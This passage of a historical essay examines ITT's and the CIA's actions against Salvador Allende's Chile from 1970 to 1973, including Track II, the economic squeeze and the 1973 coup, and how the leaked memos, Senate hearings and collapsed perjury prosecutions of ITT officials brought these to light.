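ITT's own men in Santiago learned some of this. Hal Hendrix and Robert Berrellez, who worked on the company's public relations in Latin America, sent headquarters a memo on 17 September. It said that on the night of the 15th the State Department had authorized Korry, in Nixon's name, to do everything short of sending troops to keep Allende from power. The date was right, but Nixon had given his order to the CIA that afternoon and told it not to inform Korry. Korry did have new permission from the 40 Committee to sound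 out Chilean officers about the Frei plan, though only a few days earlier the secretary of state, William Rogers, had told him to do nothing but collect information. The memo shows that ITT had good sources, but not that anyone had told the company about Track II.

By 29 September the 40 Committee had given up on Frei. Its members thought the Chilean military would probably not act unless the economy got worse, so they decided to ask American companies to help make it worse. They favoured cutting off credit to Chile and pressing firms to invest less there. The same day Broe, whom Geneen had asked in July for help against Allende, met a representative of ITT and asked the company to take a more active part. (*Chile: The Balanced View* dates Broe's economic plan to the day before.) Officials in Washington also hoped Geneen would use his influence with other businessmen. According to the CIA's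 own papers, ITT took note of what Broe said about economic warfare "but did not actively respond to it".

The documents do not explain why ITT declined to join the plan to wreck Chile's economy. The company may have thought the plan would fail, but it also had obvious reasons to stay out. Funding a candidate cost it a few hundred thousand dollars, while wrecking the economy would have hurt its own businesses in Chile, where Washington had no such investments to lose. If Allende took office anyway, he would also decide how much to pay ITT for the telephone company.

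The pressure did have an effect without ITT's help. A serious financial panic followed, but it did not move Congress or the army.

### Track II and the killing of General Schneider

Only a few people in the White House and the CIA knew about Track II. The 40 Committee never discussed it, and the State and Defense Departments did not know. Track I could also have ended in a coup, since Korry had permission to encourage one if Frei agreed. Under Track II, the CIA dealt directly with the plotters whether or not Frei agreed.

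Between 5 and 20 October the CIA made 21 contacts with senior officers in the Chilean army and police. It promised those willing to stage a coup strong American support before and after it. Roberto Viaux, a retired general who had led a barracks revolt over pay in 1969, ran one of the two main groups of plotters. General Camilo Valenzuela, who commanded the Santiago garrison, ran the other. Both groups planned to begin by kidnapping Schneider, because no coup was likely to succeed while he commanded the army.

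William Nelson, the CIA's operations chief, gave the agency's account of what happened next in a 1975 statement to the Senate, which Warren attached to his summary. By 15 October officials in Washington had decided that Viaux had almost no chance. The CIA warned him not to act too soon and broke off contact on the 18th. Valenzuela's group asked for tear gas and three sub-machine guns and planned to seize Schneider on the 19th, but the attempt failed. The CIA gave the group its weapons on 22 October. That same day Viaux's men tried to kidnap Schneider on his way to work. They shot him when he resisted, and he died three days later.

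The Church Committee concluded that the men who shot Schneider were apparently not the group that had received the guns, which the plotters later returned unused. The CIA has relied on this distinction ever since. Warren lists the agency's responsibility for the killing among the "myths" about Chile, while the National Security Archive calls the killing a "CIA-supported murder".

The two groups were less distinct than the CIA suggested. The agency knew that both planned to start by abducting Schneider, and it had encouraged both. Viaux later said, in an interview Sepulveda quotes, that Valenzuela and two other commanders were supposed to act once Schneider was out of the way. If he was telling the truth, the two groups were parts of one plan. The evidence does not show that any American wanted Schneider dead, but kidnapping an armed forces commander at gunpoint was likely to get someone killed.

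It is also unclear how much the White House knew about the CIA's coup effort. Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, testified that they had called off the coup effort after 15 October. CIA officials testified that the White House knew about their later activities. Warren admits that no document shows an order to stop.

The killing did not lead to a coup. Valenzuela and the others failed to move, and Congress confirmed Allende on 24 October.

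### Was ITT part of Track II?

No known document shows ITT paying the plotters, carrying their weapons or helping to plan the kidnapping. The Church Committee and Warren both describe the company's dealings with the CIA at some length, and neither says ITT took part in Track II.

The nearest thing to a link is another memo by Hendrix. On 16 October, six days before the shooting, he wrote to ITT headquarters that Washington had sent word to Viaux to hold back because Viaux was not ready. This was close to the truth, which was one of the most closely held secrets in the American government. Hendrix could have learned it from someone at the CIA or from the Chilean plotters, who were not discreet. ITT's management could therefore have read about a planned coup, and about Washington's contact with the man behind it, before Schneider was shot. Knowing about the plot would not make ITT a participant,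 but nothing suggests that the company warned anyone.

Broe's request of 29 September also brought ITT closer to the coup effort than the company may have realised. CIA headquarters had told the Santiago station to create a "coup climate", partly through "economic warfare", and Broe was asking ITT to help with that. The record does not show whether he told the company the purpose of the economic pressure.

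When the investigators of the 1970s asked for State Department cables from 1964 to 1970, Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told his aides to refuse, according to the National Security Archive (2025). Those cables might have revealed more about the companies' offers and about what the embassy knew of ITT's payments. They are less likely to contain proof that ITT joined Track II, because Nixon had kept the State Department out of that operation.

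## What part did ITT and other firms play in the 1973 coup?

The Chilean armed forces carried out the coup of 11 September 1973, and no known document shows ITT or any other American company helping them. ITT's documented efforts against Allende date mostly from 1970, when it tried to keep him out of office, and 1971, when it urged the US government to put economic pressure on Chile. By 1973 Chilean businesses mattered far more, especially the truck owners who went on strike and the newspaper *El Mercurio*, whose backers included the CIA and ITT.

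The CIA and ITT stayed in touch after Allende's inauguration in November 1970, but according to Warren, they spoke irregularly and only exchanged information. William Merriam, who had run ITT's Washington office, told a Senate hearing in March 1973 that William Broe of the CIA used to send messengers to collect reports from the company's men in Latin America. Latin American Press Review (1973), a radio programme from Austin, Texas, took this from the Wall Street Journal's coverage. The Church Committee reports that multinational companies also provided the CIA with cover, but does not say which companies or when.

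### ITT asks for an economic squeeze

ITT spent much of 1971 arguing with the Chilean government over the price of its telephone company, until the government took over the telephone company's management at the end of September. Merriam testified that ITT had wanted Washington to threaten Allende with economic collapse, because then "he might be more congenial toward paying us off". On this account, ITT wanted payment for the telephone company, and Allende could have ended the dispute by paying.

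ITT's eighteen-point proposal to the White House is hard to explain if the company only wanted payment. Its stated purpose was to make sure that Allende "does not get through the crucial next six months". ITT would not have needed him to fall unless it expected better terms from his successor. When Merriam testified, ITT also had a large insurance claim pending, which gave him a reason to make the company's aims sound modest.

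The Church Committee's chronology lists the proposal under October 1970 and records that the White House rejected it. Other accounts date it to October 1971, which fits the events better. In October 1970 Allende had not yet taken office, and ITT had just declined to join the CIA's plan to wreck the economy. By October 1971 the company had lost control of its most valuable Chilean business and had less to lose if the economy collapsed.

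ITT made a similar case in person in October 1971. On the 11th, the Chilean government announced that it would pay nothing for most of the copper mines it had nationalised. It had deducted what it considered excess profits since 1955, which for Anaconda and Kennecott exceeded the value of the mines. A few days later, Secretary of State William Rogers met the main American companies with investments in Chile. The political scientist Paul Sigmund (1974) describes the meeting from ITT's own memo in *The Invisible Blockade and the Overthrow of Allende*.

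ITT brought a paper with seven proposals. It wanted the U.S. government to embargo imports from Chile, withhold promised aid, block loans from the Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank, and advise private banks to stop lending to Chile.

The other companies were not enthusiastic. When Rogers asked about cutting off spare parts, the ITT memo-writer found the consensus "quite mixed". Ford's representative said his company would keep supplying parts as long as reputable banks guaranteed payment. Two or three participants thought the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, had helped by refusing to finance aircraft for Chile, but the rest had doubts. Rogers said repeatedly that the Nixon administration was a business administration, but the memo-writer still thought Rogers was going along with the State Department's "soft-line low profile policy".

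### Had Washington already decided?

The US government had adopted much of ITT's programme eleven months earlier. In November 1970, days after Allende took office, Nixon's administration issued a directive, NSDM 93, that stopped new American aid to Chile and told officials to use American influence in international lending bodies to cut off new credit. Officials were also to end government guarantees for private investment in Chile where they could, and to make sure American businesses knew about the policy. That same autumn, the US Export-Import Bank cut Chile's credit rating from B to D, its lowest category.

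The table compares ITT's requests of October 1971 with what the Church Committee and Sigmund report about American policy.

| ITT's request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Block Inter-American Development Bank loans | Already happening. The bank made two small loans to universities in January 1971 and no new ones after that |
| Use a veto or pressure at the World Bank | Already policy. The World Bank made no new loans to Chile from 1970 to 1973 |
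| Halt aid already promised | Not done. Payments under earlier agreements continued |
| Advise private banks to stop lending | Short-term American credit fell by about 90 percent, but the banks said they had made their own decisions |
| Embargo Chilean exports | Not done |

ITT was therefore asking mostly for things that Washington was already doing, and it did not get the rest. The idea of an economic squeeze came from the CIA. In September 1970 Broe described a plan to ITT's Edward Gerrity in which banks would not renew credits, and companies would slow deliveries of spare parts and withdraw technical help. According to Sigmund, ITT's New York office did contact several other companies about the plan, which is a little more involvement than the CIA's papers suggest.

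In *U.S. Policy Towards Chile* (1976), Sigmund conceded that NSDM 93, which investigators had revealed in the mid-1970s, changed his earlier conclusion that American economic pressure was mainly a response to the copper decision of October 1971. The pressure had begun almost a year before that decision, which weakens the case that the companies' losses largely explain it. Washington was still concerned about company property. The Church Committee lists compensation for nationalised American firms among the reasons for the covert campaign, alongside fears that Allende's Chile would become a model for other countries or a refuge for their revolutionaries.

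The copper companies' losses affected how Washington put pressure on Chile. In August 1971 the Export-Import Bank put off a $21 million credit for Boeing jets until Chile settled with the companies. But the bank had first announced that decision in May, two months before Chile nationalised the mines, so copper was at best part of the reason. In January 1972 Nixon declared that the United States would cut off aid to countries that took American property without reasonable compensation, and would not support international loans to them. Sigmund attributes much of this hard line to Treasury Secretary John Connally, whose department argued at length with the State Department over the wording. In talks on Chile's foreign debt, the United States was the only major creditor to refuse to reschedule payments until Chile moved towards compensating the copper companies.

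ITT's own dispute was still unresolved in mid-1972. In May Allende asked Congress to expropriate the company's telephone holdings, and on 10 July he discussed the matter with the American ambassador, Nathaniel Davis. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Chile to the Department of State*, Allende sharply criticised ITT and said he had struggled to resist demands within his government to confiscate its assets, but he offered to help privately with a change that would let an international commission value the property. He was still seeking a settlement more than three months after newspapers had published ITT's memos. By contrast, a Kennecott representative told State Department officials that autumn that the company did not want direct discussions with the Chilean government, according to the department's record of the conversation.

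### How much damage did the squeeze do?

The Church Committee published the aid figures by fiscal year. Fiscal years ran from July to June, so the last column includes the first nine months after the coup.

| $ million | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US development aid | 35.5 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Export-Import Bank | 28.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 57.0 |
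| Inter-American Development Bank | 31.9 | 45.6 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 97.3 |
| World Bank | 11.6 | 19.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| US military aid | 11.8 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 15.0 | 15.9 |

Military aid rose while economic aid almost disappeared, and lending recovered quickly once Allende was gone. Chile's creditworthiness alone does not easily explain this pattern. The Church Committee concluded that political opposition to Allende drove American economic policy more than technical judgments about Chile's finances.

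But Chile lost much more money when private banks cut their lending. Its finance minister, Orlando Millas, said in November 1972 that short-term credit from American banks had fallen from $219 million to $32 million. The evidence of government direction is weakest here. Sigmund quotes testimony from the banks, which cut their lending at different times. Chase Manhattan reduced its credit lines from $31.9 million to $5 million during 1971. Bank of America kept lending at about its 1970 level until December 1971, after Chile had suspended payments on its debt. Manufacturers Hanover withdrew gradually until early 1973.

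The banks had an interest in telling senators that nobody had given them orders, but if they had been following a common plan, they would probably have cut their lending at about the same time. ITT also probably would not have asked Rogers to advise the banks to stop lending if it had known that officials were already doing so. But Washington could influence the banks without instructing them. Private lenders paid attention to the Export-Import Bank's rating of Chile, which it had lowered before Allende's policies had had time to do much harm.

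Chile also rescheduled $800 million of debt in early 1972, drew about $90 million from the International Monetary Fund, and obtained some $600 million in credits from the socialist countries and from Western lenders. But it could use those credits only gradually and only for particular projects, so they were a poor substitute for the short-term loans that had paid for American spare parts. By late 1972 the economy ministry estimated that nearly a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine could not run for lack of parts or tyres. About a third of the state's buses were also out of service.

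The U.S. government deliberately made Chile's economic problems worse. Sigmund thinks "blockade" is the wrong word for this, and he is right that trade continued and lenders still paid out earlier loans. The Church Committee judged that the credit squeeze and the copper mine strikes together had a devastating effect on Chile's supply of foreign currency.

### The CIA's money and El Mercurio

Estimates of what the CIA spent in Chile under Allende run from $6 million to $8 million. The Church Committee's overview gives $8 million for the three years between the 1970 election and the coup, but its detailed chapter gives about $7 million, including small projects that did not need the 40 Committee's approval. Nelson's statement to the Senate, attached to Warren's summary, gives $6 million. These figures probably understate the money's buying power, because the CIA could exchange dollars on the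 Chilean black market, often at five times the official rate.

More than half of the CIA money went to opposition parties, especially the Christian Democrats. Early in 1971 it enabled the Christian Democrats and the conservative National Party to buy their own radio stations and newspapers. The CIA also paid for magazines, books and broadcasts. By 1973 it was providing over three quarters of the budget of an opposition research organisation, whose staff drafted many of the bills that opposition members introduced in Congress.

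*El Mercurio* received about $1.5 million, more than any other news outlet. Its owner, Agustín Edwards, had gone to Washington in September 1970 to get help against Allende. The 40 Committee approved $700,000 for the paper in September 1971 and another $965,000 in April 1972. The State Department's *Cool and Correct*, a guide to documents from these years, names Kissinger and Helms among the five officials who approved the second sum.

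The CIA station in Santiago had argued that *El Mercurio* could not survive without help. The government had withdrawn its advertising and intervened in the market for newsprint. American intelligence analysts were less alarmed, reporting in August 1971 that the government was trying to dominate the press but that the paper had kept its independence. Both assessments could have been right, because the paper could have been editorially independent and still running out of money.

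ITT took an interest in *El Mercurio* before the CIA made its large grants to the paper. ITT's men in Santiago recommended, in their cable of 17 September 1970, putting advertising money into a conservative newspaper in financial trouble, almost certainly this one. They also wanted ITT to press the US Information Service to circulate the paper's editorials abroad. The Church Committee found that both the American government and ITT were passing money to people associated with the paper, and that "that funding" continued after Allende took office. The committee does not say how much ITT gave, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether ITT was still paying after the inauguration or only the CIA was.

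These payments are the closest known connection between ITT and the events of 1973. In a memorandum, the CIA credited *El Mercurio* and the other outlets on its payroll with an important role in setting the stage for the coup. But the memorandum was meant to get the project renewed, so the agency had good reason to exaggerate the results. *El Mercurio* was also influential long before the CIA or ITT subsidised it, and it probably would have opposed Allende for as long as it could afford to print.

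### The strikes

Chile's truck owners stopped work in October 1972 and again from July 1973 until the coup. Shopkeepers, bus owners and professional associations struck as well. These strikes, largely by business owners and the middle class, did more to paralyse the country than anything an American company is known to have done.

The 40 Committee never approved money for the strikers. In September 1972 it gave $24,000 to a businessmen's organisation but turned down other private groups because they might support strikes. In November the CIA learned that one group it funded had passed $2,800 to strikers, against the agency's rules. It rebuked the group but gave it more money the next month.

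That sum would not have kept many trucks off the road for long. Observers agreed that the strikers could not have lasted on union funds alone, but the Church Committee could not establish who else was paying. Several private groups that received CIA money actively supported the strikes, and the political parties may have passed some of their CIA money to the strikers. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that ITT contributed.

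In August 1973 the CIA's station asked headquarters to find out whether Washington would allow maximum support for the opposition, including groups like the truck owners. Ambassador Davis agreed to the inquiry but opposed a proposal to give the strikers $25,000, which was never approved. On 20 August the 40 Committee authorised $1 million for opposition parties and private groups, on condition that Davis and the State Department agreed. None of it had reached the private groups when the armed forces seized power three weeks later.

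### The crisis inside Chile

Allende began by raising public spending and redistributing income, and at first the economy grew. The state-owned firms then ran up large losses, which the nationalised banks covered by printing money. By the time of the coup, prices were rising by several hundred percent a year. The price of copper, which earned four fifths of Chile's foreign currency, had also fallen in 1971 and 1972. The copper price reached record levels in 1973, but by then the miners were on strike and Chile had suspended shipments.

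Some of Allende's financial problems resulted from his own decisions. He turned down a standby credit from the International Monetary Fund because he thought its terms interfered too much in Chile's affairs, according to another article in *Chile: The Balanced View*. The collection was published in Santiago in 1975, under the military government, and is not a neutral source on his economic record. But Chileans at the time could see the rising prices and shortages for themselves.

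Chile's politicians could not resolve the crisis either. In the congressional elections of March 1973, Allende's coalition won 43.4 percent of the vote. This was too little to govern through Congress, but it denied his opponents the two-thirds Senate majority that might have let them impeach him. His term ran until 1976. Congress, the Supreme Court and the comptroller general each declared that his government had acted outside the law.

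Many officers had been plotting for a long time. On 29 June 1973 rebel troops attacked the presidential palace and the defence ministry before loyal units surrounded them. At Helms's meeting with Edwards in 1970, one speaker had thought a coup depended on getting General Carlos Prats to act, but Prats had become one of Allende's main protectors. On 23 August he resigned as defence minister and commander of the army. General Augusto Pinochet replaced him as army commander, and less than three weeks later the armed forces seized power.

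### What did Washington do in 1973?

The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States took a direct covert part in the coup, but it found that the CIA knew a great deal about it. By January 1972 the agency had penetrated the group of officers it thought most likely to succeed in a coup and was in contact with their leader through an intermediary. Throughout July, August and September 1973, it received reports on the plans of the officers who eventually carried out the coup.

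In December 1971 the CIA passed a Chilean officer a packet of material that included a forged letter, part of a scheme by its station in Chile to persuade senior officers that Allende was letting Cuban intelligence spy on the army. The station also drew up lists of people to arrest and buildings to seize in a coup, though the agency said it never gave these to the Chilean military. In November 1971 the station had proposed making a coup the aim of its military contacts, but headquarters refused because the 40 Committee had not authorised one.

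Chilean officers did not know about that refusal, but they knew that Washington had wanted a coup in 1970 and could see that it was still hostile to Allende. The Church Committee concluded that the United States had probably led them to think it would not object if they seized power. In a 2000 report to Congress, the CIA said that it had not instigated the coup but knew of the plotting, had intelligence relationships with some of the plotters, and probably appeared to condone what they did.

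Nelson's 1975 statement, which the CIA released in 2022, is more defensive. He told the senators that the agency "did not encourage or support" the coup, and that there had never been an effort to destabilise the government. The first claim largely fits the committee's findings, if encouragement means an explicit promise. The second is hard to believe, since the administration was trying to cut off Chile's credit while the CIA paid for a press campaign against the country's president. Nelson blamed the end of Chilean democracy on the "ruinous economic policies of a Marxist ideologue".

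Historians have argued ever since about how much responsibility the United States bears for the coup. Petras and Morley, in *On the US and the Overthrow of Allende*, accuse Sigmund of consistently playing down the American role and putting most of the blame on Allende's economic policies. Peter Kornbluh argues that Washington set out to create the conditions for a coup, even if it did not direct the one that happened. Kristian Gustafson, a historian of intelligence, thinks that writers have exaggerated the CIA's part and that Chileans were responsible for the outcome. Harmer (2008), in *The Rules of the Game*, studies both Cuban and American involvement in Allende's Chile.

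Sigmund and Kornbluh agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Sigmund accepts that the United States applied economic pressure, and Kornbluh does not claim that Americans commanded the troops. They disagree mainly about how much the pressure mattered, and the causes are hard to separate. Inflation would have been severe without the credit squeeze, but the squeeze made spare parts scarcer and made it harder for the government to recover from its mistakes. The opposition had millions of voters, but CIA money kept its parties and newspapers going between elections.

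More evidence about the CIA's dealings with the officers may still come out. The State Department's *That Chilean Guy May Have Some Problems* reports that the department's editor examined the originals of two 1973 messages from the Santiago station but did not receive copies to publish, so the department had to print older, censored versions.

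## How did the companies' roles come to light, and who was punished?

Newspapers reported ITT's dealings with the CIA within two years, but the CIA's record that United Fruit's lobbyist had asked the agency to help Guatemalan rebels stayed secret for fifty-one years. Much of this difference was luck, since someone leaked ITT's papers while senators could still question the people named in them. Even so, American courts are known to have convicted only two people, an ITT publicist and a former CIA director. Both had misled the Senate, and neither went to prison.

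### The leaked memos

ITT was already in trouble in early 1972 over a memo in which one of its lobbyists, Dita Beard, boasted of killing an antitrust investigation into an ITT merger. Jack Blum, a lawyer on the Senate staff that later investigated the company, recalls in the Tax Justice Network podcast *The Corruption Diaries* that many more ITT documents then turned up.

On 21 and 22 March the columnist Jack Anderson published two articles on ITT's efforts to stop Allende. He also gave fellow reporters 80 pages of the company's confidential papers, according to Time. O'Leary (1973) of the Star-News wrote that the papers came from ITT's Washington office, but Anderson never revealed how he got them.

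ITT and the State Department both denied any wrongdoing. The CIA note *FYI -- Allegations and Answers* (1972) records the department's statement of 23 March that the administration had "firmly rejected" any idea of thwarting Chile's constitution in 1970, and that no official had acted against this policy. The spokesman may not have known about Track II, but the department had a seat on the 40 Committee, which approved Track I, so the statement was false even about things the department knew.

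ITT's people said privately that the memos only reported what was happening in Chile, or might happen. Blum suggests another reason to read them with caution. Geneen expected every department to show a return on its payroll, and the public relations staff could do that only by writing memos about how much they had achieved. Some of the memos probably do exaggerate. But ITT had also paid Allende's opponents, which was worse than anything Anderson could prove, and it was trying to keep the evidence from the Senate.

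ITT apparently hoped to leave three documents recording its political payments in Chile with the CIA for safekeeping rather than hand them to the Senate. In *Meeting with Hal Hendrix, 11 May 1972*, CIA officer Hanke (1972) describes picking up Hendrix, ITT's publicist, on a Washington street corner and driving him to breakfast at a motel. Hendrix said that the company's lawyers were going through about 500 documents on Chile, including these three. One was a message from Edward Gerrity authorising half of what Hendrix had recommended for Alessandri.

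ITT could not destroy the documents, because at least four young lawyers in the office of its chief lawyer had read them while he was away. When he tried to transfer one of the four, the man threatened to expose the company. Hendrix thought ITT could black out the names of people and banks but could not hide that it had funded Alessandri. However, the payments stayed secret for another three and a half years.

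Hanke's memo also helps clarify whether ITT went on paying people connected with *El Mercurio* after Allende took office, which the Church Committee left unclear. Hendrix reported that Berrellez had just met a Chilean contact and told him that he had been unable to deposit "the second $100,000". The contact asked ITT to do everything it could to resume the payments, and Hendrix planned to raise the matter with Gerrity. ITT had therefore probably paid Agustín Edwards's associates at least once during Allende's presidency, or at any rate had promised to. The memo is among the government records released in 2023 under the law on President Kennedy's assassination.

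### The hearings of 1973

The Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, chaired by Frank Church of Idaho, held its hearings from 20 March to 2 April 1973, while Allende was still president. Its lawyers had first interviewed ITT executives in New York, where the subcommittee's counsel, Jerome Levinson, lost patience with their answers and warned that Hendrix and Berrellez would be in serious trouble.

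The CIA let William Broe testify only on terms it had agreed with the subcommittee's staff, and he answered a prepared list of questions. According to the CIA's *Conversations with Jerome Levinson, Multinational Corporations Subcommittee Staff, and Pat Holt* (1973), the senators then asked some questions that were not on the list, and the agency's lawyers negotiated cuts to the transcript before it was published. The CIA's general impression was that the senators had kept to the "ground rules".

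In CIA's *Text of Senate ITT Hearings 20, 21 and 22 March 1973* (1973), an officer judged William Merriam and Gerrity the most evasive and stumbling of ITT's witnesses and found Berrellez "crisper and more solid". The subcommittee treated John McCone, the former CIA director on ITT's board, with more deference than anyone else. McCone described Broe's plan for wrecking Chile's economy as part of a "shopping list" of ideas that the CIA's staff had drawn up and Helms had never approved.

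One of Berrellez's answers to the senators later led to a criminal charge. In September 1970 he had reported telling Arturo Matte, a Chilean opponent of Allende, that ITT was ready "to contribute with what was necessary". He testified that the phrase meant something slightly different in Spanish and was a courteous expression of concern. Prosecutors later called this explanation "blatantly false". The day after the testimony, Hendrix went over it with Hanke, who noted that Berrellez "apparently got safely over" the question. Ignatius (1978) found the note in court papers five years later and reported it in *ITT Aide's Perjury Trial Could Disclose Data on Ties Among Firm, CIA*.

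Geneen appeared last, on 2 April. He testified that ITT "did not take any steps to block the election" of Allende and had not given anyone money to block it. According to the Washington Post's *Bell to Disclose Decision in ITT Probe* (1978), he admitted offering the government money twice, which the CIA had declined. This supports the view that ITT made separate offers in July and September 1970. The subcommittee published its report on 21 June 1973 without having discovered ITT's payments to Alessandri's side.

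### Harrington's letter

After the coup that September, Blum tried to interest several senators in the American role and found them all cautious. The next disclosure came from the House. On 22 April 1974 William Colby, by then the CIA director, described the agency's operations in Chile to a closed session of the House Armed Services Committee. Michael Harrington, a congressman from Massachusetts, got permission to see the 48-page transcript and read it twice in June. He saw that it contradicted what officials had told the Senate the year before.

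After consulting Levinson, Harrington wrote to William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, on 18 July to ask for a full inquiry. Fulbright showed little interest. In early September Levinson had lunch with Seymour Hersh of the New York Times and quietly gave him a copy of the letter. Hersh's front-page story on 8 September 1974 reported that the CIA had spent $8 million against Allende.

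Progreso Weekly's *The CIA-in-Chile scandal at 50* (2024), which reprints the National Security Archive's account of the leak, also describes its effects in the White House. Two days before the story appeared, Kissinger assured President Gerald Ford that there had been "no attempt at a coup". The day after it appeared, Ford asked whether there would be repercussions, and Kissinger answered, "Not really." On 16 September Ford publicly defended the operations as a way of protecting Chile's democratic institutions. A White House lawyer later told him that his statement was not entirely accurate because nobody had given him all the facts.

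Harrington summarized Colby's testimony as saying that the CIA had spent the money to "destabilize" Allende's government. The word became famous, but it is impossible to tell whether Colby used it, because his testimony was still secret in 2024.

The scandal led the Senate to set up the Church Committee in January 1975. The National Security Archive has documented that the Ford administration withheld records from the committee and tried to prevent a public hearing on Chile. The committee nevertheless had CIA files to work from, unlike the 1973 subcommittee, and it revealed Track II in November and ITT's payments in December.

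### United Fruit's secrets

Americans could read a good deal about the coup in Guatemala by the early 1980s. Eisenhower's 1963 memoir had touched on the American role, and historians were using the government's archives. But the State Department's volume of documents on Latin America for 1952 to 1954, published in 1983, did not mention that the CIA had helped overthrow Árbenz.

Historians' anger at omissions like this one reached Congress, which passed a law in 1991 requiring the series to be "thorough, accurate, and reliable" and ordering government agencies to give the State Department's historians full access to their files. In the early 1990s CIA directors officially acknowledged eleven early covert actions, including the one in Guatemala, according to the State Department (2003). The CIA released a first batch of its records in 1997, including Cullather's history. The State Department's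 new volume, published on 15 May 2003, contains the chronology of Thomas Corcoran's approach to the CIA.

| What happened | When | First official confirmation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITT's talks with Broe about the election | July 1970 | Senate hearings, March 1973 | Under 3 years |
| CIA spending against Allende in office | 1970–73 | Ford's press conference, September 1974 | 1 to 4 years |
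| ITT's payments to Allende's opponents | 1970 | Church Committee, December 1975 | 5 years |
| Nixon's order for a coup in Chile | September 1970 | Church Committee, November 1975 | 5 years |
| The CIA's overthrow of Árbenz | June 1954 | CIA directors, early 1990s | Nearly 40 years |
| Corcoran's request for help for the rebels | By March 1952 | State Department volume, May 2003 | 51 years |

No congressional committee is known to have questioned United Fruit's managers under oath about the coup. By the time the CIA opened its files, nearly everyone who could have explained Corcoran's instructions was dead. Some ITT documents were also slow to come out. The National Archives' *Covert Activities in Chile*, a list of declassification appeals, includes a January 1973 CIA memo on the agency's contacts with ITT that a government panel ruled on only in 2011 or 2012.

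### The prosecutions

The Church Committee's findings showed that several witnesses had lied to the Senate in 1973. The Justice Department spent more than two years deciding what to do about it.

| Person | Position at the time of testimony | Charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harold "Hal" Hendrix | ITT public relations, Latin America | One misdemeanor, withholding information from the Senate | Pleaded guilty, November 1976; suspended one-month sentence and $100 fine |
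| Richard Helms | Former CIA director | Misdemeanor, failing to testify fully | Pleaded no contest, October 1977; suspended two-year sentence and $2,000 fine |
| Edward Gerrity | ITT senior vice president | Six felony counts | Prosecutors gave up three counts in August 1978; no known conviction |
| Robert Berrellez | ITT public relations, Latin America | Six felony counts | Prosecutors dropped the case, February 1979 |
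| Harold Geneen | ITT chairman | None | None |

Hendrix got his light sentence (Ostrow, 1978) in return for helping the prosecutors. Papers filed with his plea showed that he had told the CIA beforehand that he would give the Senate false testimony.

Helms had denied that the CIA passed money to Allende's opponents. Blum, who says he asked the question, recalls that Helms gave the false answer in a closed session. Helms argued that he had sworn an oath to protect intelligence secrets. He also threatened to reveal some of them in his defense, which strongly influenced the Justice Department. Former colleagues took up a collection and paid his fine.

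On 20 March 1978, shortly before the five-year time limit expired, the department charged Gerrity and Berrellez with perjury, obstructing the Senate inquiry and other offences. Each faced up to thirty years in prison. The charges against Gerrity covered his account of what ITT's million dollars was for. According to the Washington Post's *2 ITT Aides Charged in Chile Probe*, prosecutors also accused both men of making false statements in 1974 at an arbitration hearing over ITT's insurance claim for its Chilean property, which the company could have lost if the truth had come out.

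Both ITT officials accused of perjury kept their jobs. The New York Times' *Two I.T.T. Officials Are Accused by U.S. of Perjury on Chile* (1978) reported that the company said it still had confidence in their integrity.

Reporters asked at the time why Benjamin Civiletti, the acting deputy attorney general, had charged Geneen's subordinates but not Geneen, the chairman. Civiletti replied that the law "depends on provable facts". Edward Korry, the former ambassador, offered another explanation, telling The Harvard Crimson that a full case would have exposed the network of ties between multinational companies, the CIA and every administration since Kennedy's. Korry had felt mistreated by Washington for years, and he offered no evidence about the prosecutors' reasons.

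Civiletti's answer may have been true. Blum thought Geneen had probably lied and that the department should have prosecuted him, but he conceded that Geneen had chosen his words much more carefully than the other two. The documents also implicated Gerrity. Hendrix had told Hanke that a message from Gerrity, not Geneen, authorised money for Alessandri. Because Geneen left such messages to his subordinates, he would have been hard to convict.

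### How the ITT cases collapsed

"Graymail" is a defendant's threat, open or implied, to reveal government secrets at his trial. Sometimes he is bluffing, and asks for document after document until he finds one that the government would rather drop the case than release. But he may also need the secret material to defend himself, as Berrellez seems to have.

Berrellez's lawyer, Patrick Wall, argued that the CIA had put his client up to the perjury. Wall claimed to have proof that its officers did so on higher orders, according to *The Berrellez Case* (Kaplan and Rothenberg, 1979). Kaplan and Rothenberg were working from sealed transcripts that reached their magazine, The Nation, in a plain brown envelope. Nobody has tested Wall's proof in court. But the government's charges listed frequent meetings between ITT's men and the CIA in the year before the hearings. In April 1972 Berrellez had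 told a CIA official that he and Hendrix would deny knowing any of the agency's people in Latin America. The CIA therefore knew in advance that ITT's witnesses would lie, but without seeing the agency's files, a jury could hardly have judged whether the CIA had asked them to.

The prosecutors had tried to build a case that did not depend on those files, but a few days before the charges, President Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, met Attorney General Griffin Bell to warn him about the secrets at risk. Pound (1978) reported in *2 ITT Executives Face Trial for Lying in '73 Chile Probe* that a Senate subcommittee under Joseph Biden had recently studied 40 cases that the Justice Department had declined to prosecute because of the risk to secrets. Bell went ahead with the charges, saying that a rule against ever bringing such cases would give people "a license".

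Prosecutors then narrowed the case in stages. The Washington Star's *3 Charges Dropped Against ITT Executive* (1978) reported that in August 1978 the department told the court it would not pursue three of Gerrity's six counts, to protect national security. Those counts concerned ITT's dealings with executives of *El Mercurio*, which the CIA had also been funding. On 23 October, as Berrellez's trial opened, prosecutors removed references to Hernán Cubillos from the charges against Berrellez. Cubillos had worked for the newspaper's owners when Hendrix met him in New York in December 1972. By 1978 he was foreign minister in Chile's military government, and Wall was demanding every CIA document about him.

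The prosecutors also asked the judge, Aubrey Robinson, for an order letting them challenge Wall's evidence before the jury heard it. Robinson refused and dismissed the jury the next day. He gave the government six days to decide whether to disclose the CIA information or drop the case, according to AP's *Bring Out CIA Data or Drop Case, U.S. Told*. The Washington Post's *ITT Jury Dismissed, Deadline Set* reported that some Justice Department lawyers were by then wondering whether such prosecutions were ever possible. The department dropped the case on 8 February 1979.

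ITT's closeness to the CIA therefore protected its executives in two ways. They could talk to friendly officers before they testified, and the government later treated those conversations as secrets that it would not reveal, even to convict the executives.

### The law of 1980

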